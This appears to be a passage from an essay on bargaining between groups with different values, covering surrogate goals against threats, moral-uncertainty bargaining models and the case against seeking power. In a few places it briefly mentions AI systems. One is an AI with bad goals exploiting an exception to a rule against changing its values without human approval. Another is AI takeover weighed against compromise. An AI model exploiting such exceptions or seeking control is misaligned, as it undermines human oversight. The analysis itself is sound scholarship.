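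A buyer who expects each driver to dare one time in six would pay up to 24 × (1/6)², or two-thirds of a unit. If the buyer is right and pays that much, the drivers' expected total rises from 5⅓ to 6, the most the game can provide. The scheme is insurance in reverse, since the drivers receive a fixed sum now and pay out when things go badly. It works only if the buyer can't influence how they play, the price stays secret until afterwards, and the drivers can make up the difference with money or something else transferable.

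Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several methods on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size they considered. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements considerably more common and more valuable. It also tended to make agreeing on one harder, because payments give players something extra to bargain over.

### Whether each side would take part

An arrangement that would be better for everyone if they all adopted it can still fail because nobody wants to adopt it. Each party might expect the others to respond by bargaining harder. The parties might also insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original problem.

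DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, look for conditions under which each party would choose to take part. The parties bargain through computer programs that can read one another's code. In one example, two AI assistants must agree on a time for their users to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both users get 0. Each assistant might insist on its user's favorite slot because it expects the other to give way.

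The solution is to add a fallback to each program. If the programs' demands clash, each program lists outcomes it would accept that are no worse for either side than the clash. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the result of the clash stands.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, given certain beliefs, no party expects to lose by making its list long enough to guarantee a minimum for both sides. Each party's minimum is the worst it does in any efficient (Pareto-optimal) outcome. In the meeting example, this is 1 for each party, which the third slot provides. Offering this fallback doesn't reward aggression, because the other side gets no more from it than it would have got by conceding completely.

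In Alice and Bob's case, this guarantee is weak. If Bob could hand over everything he owns, one efficient outcome would give Alice all 100 units and leave him with nothing, so his guaranteed minimum would be 0. If she spent 5 units on cruelty, he would end up at 0 even without the guarantee. The guarantee would help him if she threatened to spend 20 units, since carrying out that threat would leave him at −150. It only rules out futures worse, by his values, than losing everything, so he could still lose everything. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that their approach can't, in general, guarantee more than this minimum.

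The proof assumes that the programs can read one another exactly, that the parties submit them at the same time and that everyone knows everyone's payoffs. The parties must also be certain that nobody will punish them for offering a fallback. In a research agenda published in April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that a party might ignore the details of a program and bargain harder against anyone who offers a fallback at all. The published program offers its fallback even to opponents who have become more aggressive. Opponents could exploit this, though the problem looks fixable.

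More generally, people may demand more once conflict does less harm, just as insured people may take more risks. Someone who would have demanded 50% might demand 60%. The other side would foresee this and might refuse to take part. The agenda therefore includes finding ways to keep each party's demands what they would have been without the safeguard. One way is to give an AI system its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. It would then still have something to lose from threats when it set its demands.

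### Bargaining rules that resist threats

Surrogate goals, by design, leave threats as profitable as before. To change how profitable threats are, the parties could agree on a different rule for dividing the gains. One well-known rule is Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai's cooperative-competitive value. It gives each party half of the largest total payoff the two could achieve together, then adjusts for how well each would do in a zero-sum contest over the difference between their payoffs.

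For Alice and Bob, this rule gives the same result as Nash's model of threats, with 72.5 units for her and 27.5 for him. The rule guarantees an efficient outcome, so nobody carries out a threat. It also guarantees each party at least what it could secure by itself whatever the other did, but for Bob that minimum is 0, because Alice can reduce him to 0.

A proposal called ROSE, from the online forum LessWrong, aims to resist such threats. The simplest way would be to ignore any action a party would take only to hurt another. Alice does not value cruelty itself, so the disagreement point would be 50 units each, and she would gain nothing by threatening Bob.

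It is hard to get Alice to accept such a rule when another would give her 22.5 more units. If Bob insists on it anyway, he is again relying on a policy of refusal. If two parties insist on different rules, each may regard the other's demands as extortion. Safe Pareto improvements avoid this problem because the parties don't have to agree on what is fair.

### Laws against threats

An enforceable ban would protect Bob's resources as well as the animals. Forethought concludes that preventing value-destroying threats is worth serious effort, even if it requires sacrifices, because most of the moral views it considers are sensitive to them.

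Forethought isn't sure that every party would accept a ban on threats, and their acceptance may depend on when they vote. If Alice already knows that threats will get her 72.5 units instead of 50, she will want 22.5 units in return for her support, and agreeing to that would be giving in to extortion. If she and Bob vote before either knows who will be able to threaten the other, then without a ban each has an even chance of ending up with 72.5 or 27.5 units, which averages 50, the same as with a ban. Parties with linear preferences would then lose nothing by supporting the ban, and they would gain if there were any chance of someone carrying out a threat. Parties with diminishing returns would have a further reason to support it, because it would remove a risk. But whoever turned out to have the advantage would later want to repeal the ban, so its enforcers would have to be stronger than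 that party.

The law would also have to separate threats from hard bargaining. If a majority refuses to sell distant galaxies except at an extreme price, a broad ban might force it to sell, while a narrow one would let threateners present their demands as ordinary refusals to trade. Legislators could avoid judging motives by banning certain acts outright. If nobody may torture animals, it doesn't matter whether Alice planned to do so anyway. This works for acts that almost everyone condemns, but not when one group sincerely wants what another most fears. A majority could also use the power to ban things that only a minority values.

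Bans on the worst acts could also support surrogate goals. If cruelty is illegal but destroying one's own property isn't, threateners have a reason to threaten the harmless act instead.

### How much danger would remain

In an earlier example, executed threats used 1% of all resources and cancelled out all the value achieved with 50% of them. If the same 1% had been used to destroy property or make platinum spheres, the future would have had 50% of achievable value. Surrogate goals that everyone adopted and believed in could therefore remove almost all the damage from executed threats.

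They would do nothing about extortion, so Bob could still end up with 27.5 units. Refusal, fairer bargaining rules and bans could protect more of his resources, but threateners have good reason to resist all of them.

Threateners have little reason to oppose surrogate goals, which leave them no worse off, and their targets have a lot to gain. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AI systems will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements such as these without being told to, but it isn't confident. It mainly worries that people or early AI systems will rule them out by accident. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war might then leave nobody to approve a surrogate goal. The center suggests an exception for this case, but it would need very careful wording because an AI with bad goals could try to exploit it.

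Few people are working on these proposals. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop in February on what AI companies could do, and has begun testing whether models make commitments that would rule out safe improvements. It describes its capacity for this work as "very limited".

A minority with the correct values would have an especially strong reason to adopt surrogate goals if those values give great weight to suffering. It wouldn't need anyone's permission, but potential threateners would need to believe that it had adopted them. It would be wise to adopt them before it started to bargain.

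## What bargaining models of moral uncertainty show

The groups discussed so far were each sure of their own values. A person who is unsure which values are correct has a similar problem, because the moral theories she finds plausible recommend different uses of the same time and money. Some philosophers suggest that she should act as if delegates representing those theories had bargained over what she does. Their models show what compromise between values looks like without the threat of rival powers or broken promises.

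### Expected moral value

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence (degree of belief) in a theory that counts only human welfare and favors the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. She has 30% credence in a theory that also counts other vertebrates and favors linguine with clams, and 10% in one that counts all animals and favors lentil curry. The remaining 20% is in a theory that forbids pork and allows either of the other dishes.

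If Kira follows the theory she finds most likely, she will eat the pie, although she is 60% sure eating it is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she will eat the clams, which have a 50% chance of being permissible. Neither rule takes account of how wrong eating each dish would be.

The standard answer is to maximize expected moral value, which philosophers usually call expected choiceworthiness. Kira scores each option by each theory, multiplies each score by her credence in that theory, and adds up the results:

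*E*(*a*) = *p*₁*v*₁(*a*) + *p*₂*v*₂(*a*) + …

Here *p*₁ is her credence in the first theory and *v*₁(*a*) is the value of option *a* according to it. She would probably choose the curry, since she would give up only a little pleasure to avoid what might be a serious wrong. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this approach at book length in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Its main attraction is that people already handle uncertainty about ordinary facts this way.

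One problem is that the scores have to share a scale. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* compares total utilitarianism with average utilitarianism. Suppose a unit of total happiness matters as much on the total view as a unit of average happiness does on the average view. If the population then grows from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halves, the change matters 12 billion times as much on the total view as on the average view. A different exchange rate could make the stakes equal in this case, but at that rate, adding a billion people to the original 6 billion while lowering the average by 0.1% would matter about 83 times as much on the total view. Lloyd concludes that no rate is plausible in every case.

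The other problem, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that the theory with the largest stakes can dominate even when it is very unlikely to be true. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that one flourishing galaxy is as good as things can get, and gives total utilitarianism the other 0.1%. To put both on one scale, she assumes that the first such galaxy is worth 1 on either theory. She can have that galaxy for certain, or take a one-in-a-million chance of 20 billion of them and otherwise get nothing. On total utilitarianism the gamble is worth 20,000, so its expected moral value is about 20, compared with 1 for the safe option. To maximize expected moral value, she should therefore risk a wonderful future for the sake of a theory she thinks is almost certainly false.

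She could avoid both problems by rescaling each theory's scores so that the best available option gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The safe option would then win by 0.999 to 0.001. But each theory's scores would depend on which options were available, so a terrible option that nobody would choose could change the result.

### Three ways for theories to bargain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a different approach in 2006 and described it briefly in 2009. He imagined a moral parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the person acts on the result.

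Under ordinary majority rule, 51 of 100 delegates could ignore the other 49. Newberry and Ord therefore favor proportional chances voting, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a reason to offer a small minority something in return for its votes. To keep the person from doing something that 90% of her delegates oppose, Newberry and Ord have the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, when the option with the most votes actually wins. In Kira's parliament, 60 of the 100 delegates firmly oppose the pork pie and none strongly objects to the curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win.

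Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and use the weighted Nash formula, with credences as the weights. The formula needs no common scale between theories, because multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten multiplies the weighted product of the delegates' gains by the same factor for every option, so the best option doesn't change.

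Lloyd's model is closer to a market. Each delegate owns a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in that delegate's theory, and can spend or trade that share. If a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favors global health and 40% in one that favors fighting climate change, and the delegates make no trades, she divides her donations 60 to 40.

Trade becomes useful when the delegates care about different decisions. In one of Lloyd's examples, two theories have 50% credence each, and the person has 100 units to spend now and 100 later. One delegate cares most about something that can be bought only now, and the other about something that can be bought only later. If each delegate spends half of the units both times, both score 750. If the first decides all the spending now and the second decides all of it later, both score 1,100.

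*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) develops this model further and compares it with Ord's moral trade. In its example, a donor is torn between a theory that favors creating more happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. If each theory's delegate spent half her money, one half would go to a fertility charity and the other to a contraception charity, and the two donations would cancel out. Both delegates do better if all the money goes to a charity that protects children from malaria.

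### Two cases with credences of 90% and 10%

Suppose a person controls all the resources there are and has 90% credence in one theory and 10% in another. Both are linear, and each sees no value in the other's favorite use of resources. If the first theory's use gets a share *x*, the theories score the result at *x* and 1 − *x*. Suppose also that both delegates would get nothing without a deal. The weighted Nash solution then maximizes

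*x*^0.9 × (1 − *x*)^0.1.

It is easier to maximize the logarithm, 0.9 ln *x* + 0.1 ln(1 − *x*). At the highest point its slope is zero:

0.9/*x* − 0.1/(1 − *x*) = 0.

So 0.9(1 − *x*) = 0.1*x*, which gives *x* = 0.9. The first use gets 90% of the resources and the second gets 10%, matching the credences.

Now suppose that 1% of the resources gives the first theory everything it values, and that its score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its share grows to 1%. Up to 1%, giving the first theory more raises the product, because its score grows by a much larger percentage than the other theory's score falls. Beyond 1%, its score stays at 1 while the other keeps falling, so the product is highest at exactly 1%. The theory with 10% credence gets the other 99%.

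This result also holds without a sharp cutoff. With the satiable formula used earlier, where 0.001% of resources provides half the value, the satiable theory gets about 0.94% of the resources and a score of 99.9%. With the cutoff at 1%, the division is the same for any credence in the satiable theory from 1% up to just below certainty.

The other methods don't all agree:

| Method | Share for the 10% theory if both are linear | Share for the 10% theory if 1% satisfies the other |
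|---|---|---|
| Expected moral value, each theory scored from 0 to 1 | 0% | 99% |
| Moral parliament with proportional chances | Possibly 0% | About 99% |
| Weighted Nash solution, nothing without a deal | 10% | 99% |
| Property rights | 10% | 10% to 99% |

In the linear case, expected moral value gives the 10% theory nothing because each unit of resources adds 0.9 if it goes to the first use and only 0.1 if it goes to the second. The parliament may give the same result. Its delegates expect a lottery that the 90% theory has a 90% chance of winning. Delegates with linear preferences value that lottery exactly as much as a 90–10 division, so they have no reason to agree on the division. If they all vote for their favorite use instead, the 90% theory has the most votes and gets all the resources.

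The Nash formula also ranks dividing the resources and holding a 90–10 lottery for all of them equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the formula. People who want to split a donation between two causes would seldom be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole amount.

A hybrid good improves the outcome in the linear case a little. If some use of resources scores 0.7 on both theories, the Nash solution puts a third of the resources into it and the rest into the use that scores highest on the first theory. The outcome still scores 0.9 on the first theory, and its score on the second rises from 0.1 to about 0.23. A real minority with 10% of the resources could also get at most about 0.23 from such a hybrid by trading, according to the formula given earlier.

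The property-rights model has a range in the last column because the first delegate owns 90% of the resources and needs only 1%, so it neither gains nor loses by giving up the other 89%. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a man can buy a new car or donate to charity. One delegate thinks he must donate, while the other thinks he may do either. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that the second delegate's share may properly go to either option. Lloyd's rule for settling bargains considers only Pareto-optimal outcomes, so it would give the linear theory 99%. But if the first delegate had even a slight use for the other 89%, it would keep all of it, and the linear theory would be left with 10%.

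### What happens without a deal

These differences come mostly from the disagreement point, which is what would happen if bargaining failed. That is at least partly a matter of fact when real groups bargain, but bargaining between theories in one person's head is only a metaphor, so no fact settles it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss several candidates, including the worst available result for each theory, a lottery weighted by credence, and doing nothing.

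The choice of what happens if bargaining fails can matter more than the credences. In the case with two linear theories, suppose that without a deal the person would put half of her resources to the second theory's use and waste the rest. Only the other half is then in dispute, and the first theory gets 90% of it, or 45% of the total, despite its 90% credence. Now suppose instead that without a deal the second theory would get nothing, but the outcome would be nine times as bad for the first theory as getting everything would be good. The Nash solution then gives all the resources to the second theory, which has only 10% credence. So the method is still prone to fanaticism, though less so than maximizing expected moral value.

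Lloyd avoids an arbitrary choice of disagreement point by letting each delegate fall back on its own share of the budget. He also objects that the Nash version reduces the influence of theories with diminishing returns, which he sees no reason to do. If a theory with 60% credence values a share *h* of the budget at √*h*, and its rival is linear, the Nash solution gives the first theory only about half of the budget when the disagreement point is a lottery, and about 43% when it is nothing for either side.

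His objection has some force when the returns diminish slowly, because the 60% theory then gives up something it values, but much less when 1% of the resources is enough for it. Keeping 89% of everything idle, out of fairness to a theory that had no use for it, would be a mistake according to the other theory and would gain nothing according to the first. For a single person, the 99% answer seems better.

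### Dividing up theories and decisions

Someone who follows the moral theory she finds most likely gets different advice depending on how she counts theories. If she has 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, she follows utilitarianism. If she splits utilitarianism into ten equally likely versions, each has 9% and she follows egoism, even if all ten versions recommend the same action.

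Under the weighted Nash formula, splitting a theory into identical copies doesn't change its influence. A theory with credence 0.9 contributes its gain raised to the power 0.9, and ten copies with credence 0.09 each contribute the same amount when multiplied together. Kaczmarek and colleagues use an unweighted version, in which credences affect only what each delegate owns at the start. There, splitting a theory would give its side more bargainers and so more of the gains from trade. The same thing happened with real groups, where counting the majority as 99 people instead of one bloc reduced the minority's share from 50.5% to 2%.

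Dividing up decisions causes more trouble. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, whose credence is split evenly between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. Total utilitarianism slightly favors killing the one person and strongly favors reducing extinction risk, while common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favors giving to the homeless.

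If Jenny considers the choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, and the two tosses have an expected value of zero on both theories. If she considers the choices together, the solution is to let the two people die and give the money to reduce extinction risk, which scores 9 out of a possible 10 on both theories.

Voting has a related defect. If three equally likely theories rank three options in different orders, a parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so its recommendation depends on which pair it votes on.

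Considering every decision of a lifetime at once would remove these problems, but nobody could do it. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that the options should be the plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can easily make both choices together, so she would reach the better result. This seems sensible, although it makes the right action depend on how far ahead a person can plan. The problem is smaller for someone deciding how to divide the resources of the cosmos, since that one decision already covers most of what the theories disagree about.

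### Whether high-stakes theories get too little

A method that resists fanaticism may ignore stakes that should count. Lloyd considers a person who moves her credence from one theory to an otherwise identical one on which everything matters a hundred times as much. This could change most of what she does under expected moral value, but it changes nothing in his model. In the galaxy example, if the disagreement point were the worst available result for each theory, the weighted Nash solution would give the gamble only a 0.1% chance, and that chance would be the same with a trillion times as many galaxies to win.

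Lloyd replies that it makes no sense to say one theory's stakes are larger than another's. MacAskill and colleagues offer what looks like a clear counterexample, two forms of utilitarianism that differ only in whether animals count. Saving a human life seems to matter equally on both, so more is at stake on the theory that counts animals whenever animals are affected. Lloyd answers that the humans-only form arguably values humans more, because animals' interests can never outweigh theirs on that view. This isn't very convincing, since both forms value a human life for the same reason, the wellbeing in it. If even a few such comparisons make sense, bargaining models leave out relevant information.

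A better reply is that delegates can use their influence where it matters most on their theory, as they did when one decided how to spend money now and the other decided later. This protects a theory on which some decisions matter far more than others, but not one on which every decision matters more than it does on rival theories.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of expected moral value, mainly because of the coin-tossing and the problem of dividing up decisions. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt thought that neither approach was clearly better when they published the paper in 2024.

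### How far the analogy with real groups goes

Satiable and linear moral theories combine well when one person is uncertain between them, as they do when different groups hold them, because the satiable theory takes few resources to satisfy. This result doesn't depend on bargaining, since maximizing expected moral value also gives the linear theory 99% of the resources once both theories are put on the same scale. Two linear theories are still hard to reconcile, both within one person and between groups.

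But in these models a single person controls all the resources, so nobody has to sell anything. A real majority with secure property can keep resources it has no use for, as the majority did in the case with only one kind of resource. The property-rights model is closest to this situation, so it is the only one that may leave the linear theory with 10%.

The weights also differ, because a theory's credence doesn't measure the power of the people who believe in it. Suppose everyone on Earth has 90% credence in a view that 1% of their resources would satisfy and 10% in the same linear view. If they all follow the weighted Nash solution from a starting point of nothing, 99% of the world's resources go to the linear view without any trade. Suppose instead that 90% of people are certain of the first view and 10% are certain of the second. The average credence is the same, but if property is secure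 and there is only one kind of resource, the linear view may get no more than 10%. Uncertainty within each person can therefore give the linear view resources that it couldn't get through trade between people. Credences can also respond to evidence and argument, but people with better reasons for their views don't necessarily have more wealth or military power.

Promises between imaginary delegates need no courts or inspectors, but they bind less firmly than real contracts. In another of Lloyd's examples, a person has a 20% chance of receiving 100 more units later. One delegate gives way now in return for a promise that, if the units arrive, about 75 of them will go to its preferred use. Lloyd thinks that when they do arrive, the person should rework the deal as if she had always known they would, which gives that use only about 55. He also thinks that a theory should lose most of its claims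 under past deals if she stops believing it. Real parties who insure each other, or who bet on which moral view will prove right, need the loser to keep the agreement even after everyone knows the result.

Threats have no obvious place in these models, because delegates can act only through the person, and she has no reason to torture animals to put pressure on part of herself. Threats can still affect the bargain through the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals count. His options include giving cash to poor people, which scores 10 on both theories, and eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans, which scores 15 if animals count and 9 if they don't. He could also fund a vegan campaign, which scores 20 if animals count and 0 if they don't.

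With equal credences, and with each theory's worst score among these options as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is to eradicate the disease. A fourth applicant then proposes painful and nearly useless experiments on rats, which score −50 on the theory that values animals and 0 on the other. Nobody would fund the experiments, but they work just like a threat, because they make failure to agree much worse for the delegate who cares about animals. The solution changes to giving cash, which that delegate likes less.

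The grant-maker can solve this by excluding from the calculation any option that is worse on one theory and no better on the other, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest. Real groups can't remove a threat by changing the formula, because whoever made the threat can still carry it out.

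## What to do if you think your values are correct but may be wrong

If only a narrow range of futures come close to the best, and most people will never aim for them, someone who thinks she knows which futures those are may decide to seek power. Other people will probably use whatever they control for something nearly worthless by her values, so she can secure more value only by controlling more herself. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some readers to draw this conclusion from their doubts about moral convergence, and they argue against it. Seeking power works only if her values are correct, she can gain enough power to matter, and she still acts on those values once she has it.

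### Five groups that could each be right

Suppose five groups hold different moral views, exactly one view is correct, and each is equally likely to be correct. If one group takes control and pursues an ideal that is worthless on the other four views, there is a 20% chance of securing all achievable value and an 80% chance of securing none, so the expected value is 20%. If the groups instead find a compromise that gives each 60% of what it wants, the future has 60% of achievable value whichever view is correct.

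A member who trusts her own group more than the others would need to be over 60% sure of its view to prefer control to the compromise, even if control were guaranteed. In practice, a bid for control might fail. Suppose she is 90% sure, divides the other 10% equally among the rival views, and expects one of the rivals to take control if her group fails. If her group has an even chance of success, the bid has an expected value of about 46%. That chance would have to be above about 66% for the bid to beat the compromise.

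The philosopher Simon May denies that fallibility gives anyone a principled reason to compromise. According to Kappel (2018), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, May argues that if a moral question is hard enough to make someone doubt her own position, she should doubt the position halfway to her opponent's just as much. Kappel agrees that lower confidence doesn't by itself favor compromise, but he thinks it favors compromise indirectly. People should give less weight to moral claims they are less sure of, he argues, so concerns that both sides share, such as respect and inclusion, count for relatively more.

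May's argument shows that a compromise is no more likely than either original position to be the best policy, but a compromise can have the highest expected score even if it is certain not to be the best. If someone has 60% credence in her own view and 40% in her opponent's, a compromise that scores 0.7 on both views has an expected score of 0.7, while her favorite policy, which scores 1 on her view and 0 on her opponent's, has 0.6. Models of moral uncertainty apply the same reasoning within one person. This case for compromise requires her to find her opponent's view plausible. As Kappel points out, she might lose confidence in her own view and still think her opponent's is almost certainly wrong. With 50% credence in her own view and 5% in her opponent's, the same compromise would have an expected score of about 0.39 and her favorite policy 0.5, if both score zero on every other view.

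### When all five views are linear

The 60% compromise depends on satiable preferences, hybrid goods or some other source of gains from trade. If all five views are linear and no group values the others' projects, an equal division gives each group 20%. The expected value is then 20% with or without compromise, and anyone even slightly more than 20% confident in her own view would prefer her group to have control.

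But her group would have to fight for it. If all five groups are equally likely to win, fighting has an expected value of 20% however confident she is, because whichever group is correct has a one-in-five chance of winning. If fighting destroyed a tenth of all resources, the expected value would fall to 18%, and she should accept the equal division. In a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Matthew Barnett similarly argues that as taking over the world gets easier for AI systems, its advantage over compromise can shrink, so even a small loss from violence may outweigh it.

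Compromise is also less risky, but this matters less than it seems. MacAskill argues that a country should much prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of the whole pie. That is right if the country's preferences are satiable, but on a linear view the two are equally good. On that view, a guaranteed fifth of achievable value is better than a one-in-five chance of all of it only for someone who is cautious about moral uncertainty itself.

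A better reason to compromise is that it may make mistaken values easier to correct. Suppose there is a 30% chance that further reflection will lead all five groups to adopt the correct view. The equal division then has an expected value of 30% + (70% × 20%) = 44%. Control by one group would have the same expected value if that group were just as willing to learn. But if a ruler with the wrong view had only a 10% chance of changing course, the expected value would be 20% + (80% × 10%) = 28%. The case for compromise between linear views therefore depends heavily on whether rulers are harder to correct than rivals who have to keep dealing with one another.

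### A billionth of all power

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main reply is about where a person's efforts would do the most good. They consider three possible worlds. In a world with almost no convergence, people who reflect under good conditions rarely reach the same moral view. In a world with broad convergence, a reasonably large fraction of humans, aliens and AI systems reach the same view through such reflection and act on it. In the third world, humans generally agree with one another but not with other beings. They think this is less likely, because shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target. Anything that did lead humans there, such as much better arguments for the correct view, should lead other beings there too.

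They accept that, without convergence, there would be an argument for seeking power. But suppose someone has a billionth of all power. Because she may be able to trade or influence major decisions, they suppose the future is on track to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she controlled everything. If she spends her life multiplying her power a hundredfold, the future achieves only a millionth of that value.

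They suppose that, with broad convergence, humanity has an 80% chance of survival and a surviving future would have 10% of achievable value. They think one person could raise the chance of survival by more than one in 100,000, or the value of a surviving future by more than one part in a million. If so, she would do more good this way than by seeking power in the other world.

The arithmetic is roughly right. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 adds a tenth of that, or one millionth of achievable value. Raising the value of a surviving future by a millionth adds 0.8 millionths. It is harder to check whether one person can do this much, and MacAskill and Moorhouse offer the claim only as their impression. It can't be true of very many people, since 20,000 people who each raised the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would remove the entire 20% risk. It is more plausible for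 a capable person while few others are working on the same problems.

She also has to consider how likely each world is. If her best work would add one millionth in a world with broad convergence, and seeking power would add one millionth in a world without it, she should plan for whichever world is more likely. If her work would instead add ten millionths, she should seek power only if she is more than about 91% sure that there will be almost no convergence.

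In a footnote, Forethought concedes that the argument fails for people who are already extremely powerful. Suppose the head of a government or an AI company has 1% of all power and could get 10%. Without convergence, the extra power would add nine percentage points of achievable value by her own values, even before any trade. With convergence, removing every risk to survival would add only two points. The argument is therefore weakest for the people whose pursuit of power would be most dangerous, and they need other reasons for restraint.

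### Fragile and robust futures

Carl Shulman made a related argument in his comment on MacAskill and finm's summary. He doubted that anyone could bring a future with very many fragile factors close to the best. Making such a future ten times better might only raise it from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best possible. But if better reasoning, better bargaining and greater wealth would lead people to the best future anyway, preventing one disaster could save all of it. Lowering the chance of such a disaster by one in a million would then do about 1,000 times as much good as the tenfold improvement. Shulman's example of a disaster is a permanent dictatorship under a capricious human or AI, which a bid for power might produce.

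MacAskill agreed with this for futures that are robust because people will converge on the correct values. For fragile futures with only a few factors, he suggested working on cases where society has every factor right except one, or trying to improve all the factors together.

He thought the argument fails when the future is robust because the correct values are easy to satisfy. The best future on a satiable view may matter much less than the best future on a linear one, so it would be "a big mistake" to count each as 100% and compare them directly. His own comparison of worlds with and without convergence could have the same problem. If one world has moral facts and the other has none, a millionth of achievable value may not mean the same thing in both.

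MacAskill gives another reason for caring less about the world without convergence, though he and Moorhouse call it much more debatable. He expects that his preferences after reflection would be closer to common sense in that world. If those preferences were satiable, he would need little power to satisfy them.

The case for improving all the factors together can also support rule by one person. In the toy model where value is the product of five factors, the expected result is about 3% if the factors vary independently and about 17% if they always rise and fall together, even though each factor has the same average in both cases. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill notes that one decision-maker could therefore be better than many, even if she did somewhat worse on each factor. He finds this intriguing but, given the terrible record of centralised power, wants much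 more investigation before anyone acts on it. The argument also depends on a ruler who does well on one factor doing well on the others, and someone who is right about what makes a life happy could easily be wrong about how many lives there should be.

### Opponents who reason the same way

The argument for seeking power is available to all five groups and will seem equally convincing to each. If they all act on it, they end up in the contest that every group had reason to avoid. MacAskill suggests that people should often act as if they didn't know which group they belonged to. They would then prefer making the pie larger to enlarging one group's slice.

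He also argues, on practical grounds, that other people will help with a project they also want but will distrust anyone who seeks power in order to do good, because selfish people can say the same thing. The distrust may be justified, because a person can misjudge what she would do with power. She might give in to temptation, hear only from people who flatter her, or come to want different things. She may also be wrong about her current motives, because evolution could favor people who sincerely believe they would rule well but serve themselves once in power.

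These reasons don't rule out gaining influence. MacAskill points out that well-meaning people can trust bad actors too much, and that the movements for abolition, women's suffrage and civil rights spent decades building influence. But those movements had to persuade others, which gave people who disagreed a chance to show them where they were wrong.

Even groups that want exactly the same thing have a reason to hold back from drastic action. If several people could each take a drastic step, and each will take it if she thinks it would do more good than harm, then the one who most overestimates its value decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, the step has a true value of −1, and each person's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard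 deviation of 1. One person acting alone would take the step about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person takes it rises to about 58% with five people and about 97% with twenty.

The proposed remedy is for each person to become less likely to act alone. People can share what they know, or defer to a vote while continuing to disagree. If they can't communicate, each can ask what a step is probably worth, assuming everyone else has decided against it. In a version of the model where steps are as likely to be good as bad, four people should each act only if they estimate the value at 1 or more, instead of anything above zero.

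The model doesn't fully fit a bid for power, because in the model a step has the same value whoever takes it. It applies better to irreversible steps that many groups could take for similar reasons, such as sending out the first probes to claim other galaxies.

As *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses, Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their remedy. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of independent action better than its failures, and that past societies may have discouraged it too much for other reasons. As an example of a failure, they cite Thomas Austin, who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do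 little harm. History is a weaker guide to steps that would give one group permanent control, since later generations could respond to most past mistakes.

### Strategies that don't depend on being right

Someone who may be wrong can work on institutions that let many views trade and argue. These help whichever view is correct, and they may be easier to agree on now than later. Forethought notes that people don't yet know what they would value after long reflection, so they might now accept a shared process for reflecting that they would reject once they knew the results. A commenter in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why anyone should aim at a narrow target that humanity will probably miss, instead of improving society's ability to move towards better futures. The second approach seems wiser for someone unsure where the target is, though they still need some idea of what counts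 as better.

Keeping options open is useful for the same reason. MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. This helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Temporary arrangements suit questions nobody can answer yet, such as what rights AI systems should have.

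Some people don't want to leave options open. Moorhouse contrasts people who think a great future must remain recognisably human with people who think it must be radically different from humanity today. He thinks the two groups might be able to trade. For example, the first could get lasting protection for human societies in one region while the second kept its options open elsewhere.

A confident person can also make the bets on moral claims described earlier, because if her view is wrong, she loses only resources she would have spent acting on it.

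She can protect against being wrong by giving a small share of resources to satiable views. Suppose she controls everything and has 50% credence in her own linear view and 5% in each of ten satiable views. If she spends everything on her own view, she expects 50% of achievable value. If she instead gives 0.1% of resources to each satiable view, she achieves 99% of the possible value on each of them, by the formula used earlier. She also achieves 99% on her own view, because she still spends 99% of resources on it, so her expected value rises to 99%. This calculation treats full success on each view as equally important, which MacAskill warns against. But even if success on her own view matters far more, she gives up only 1% of what she could achieve on that view.

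### Compromises to refuse

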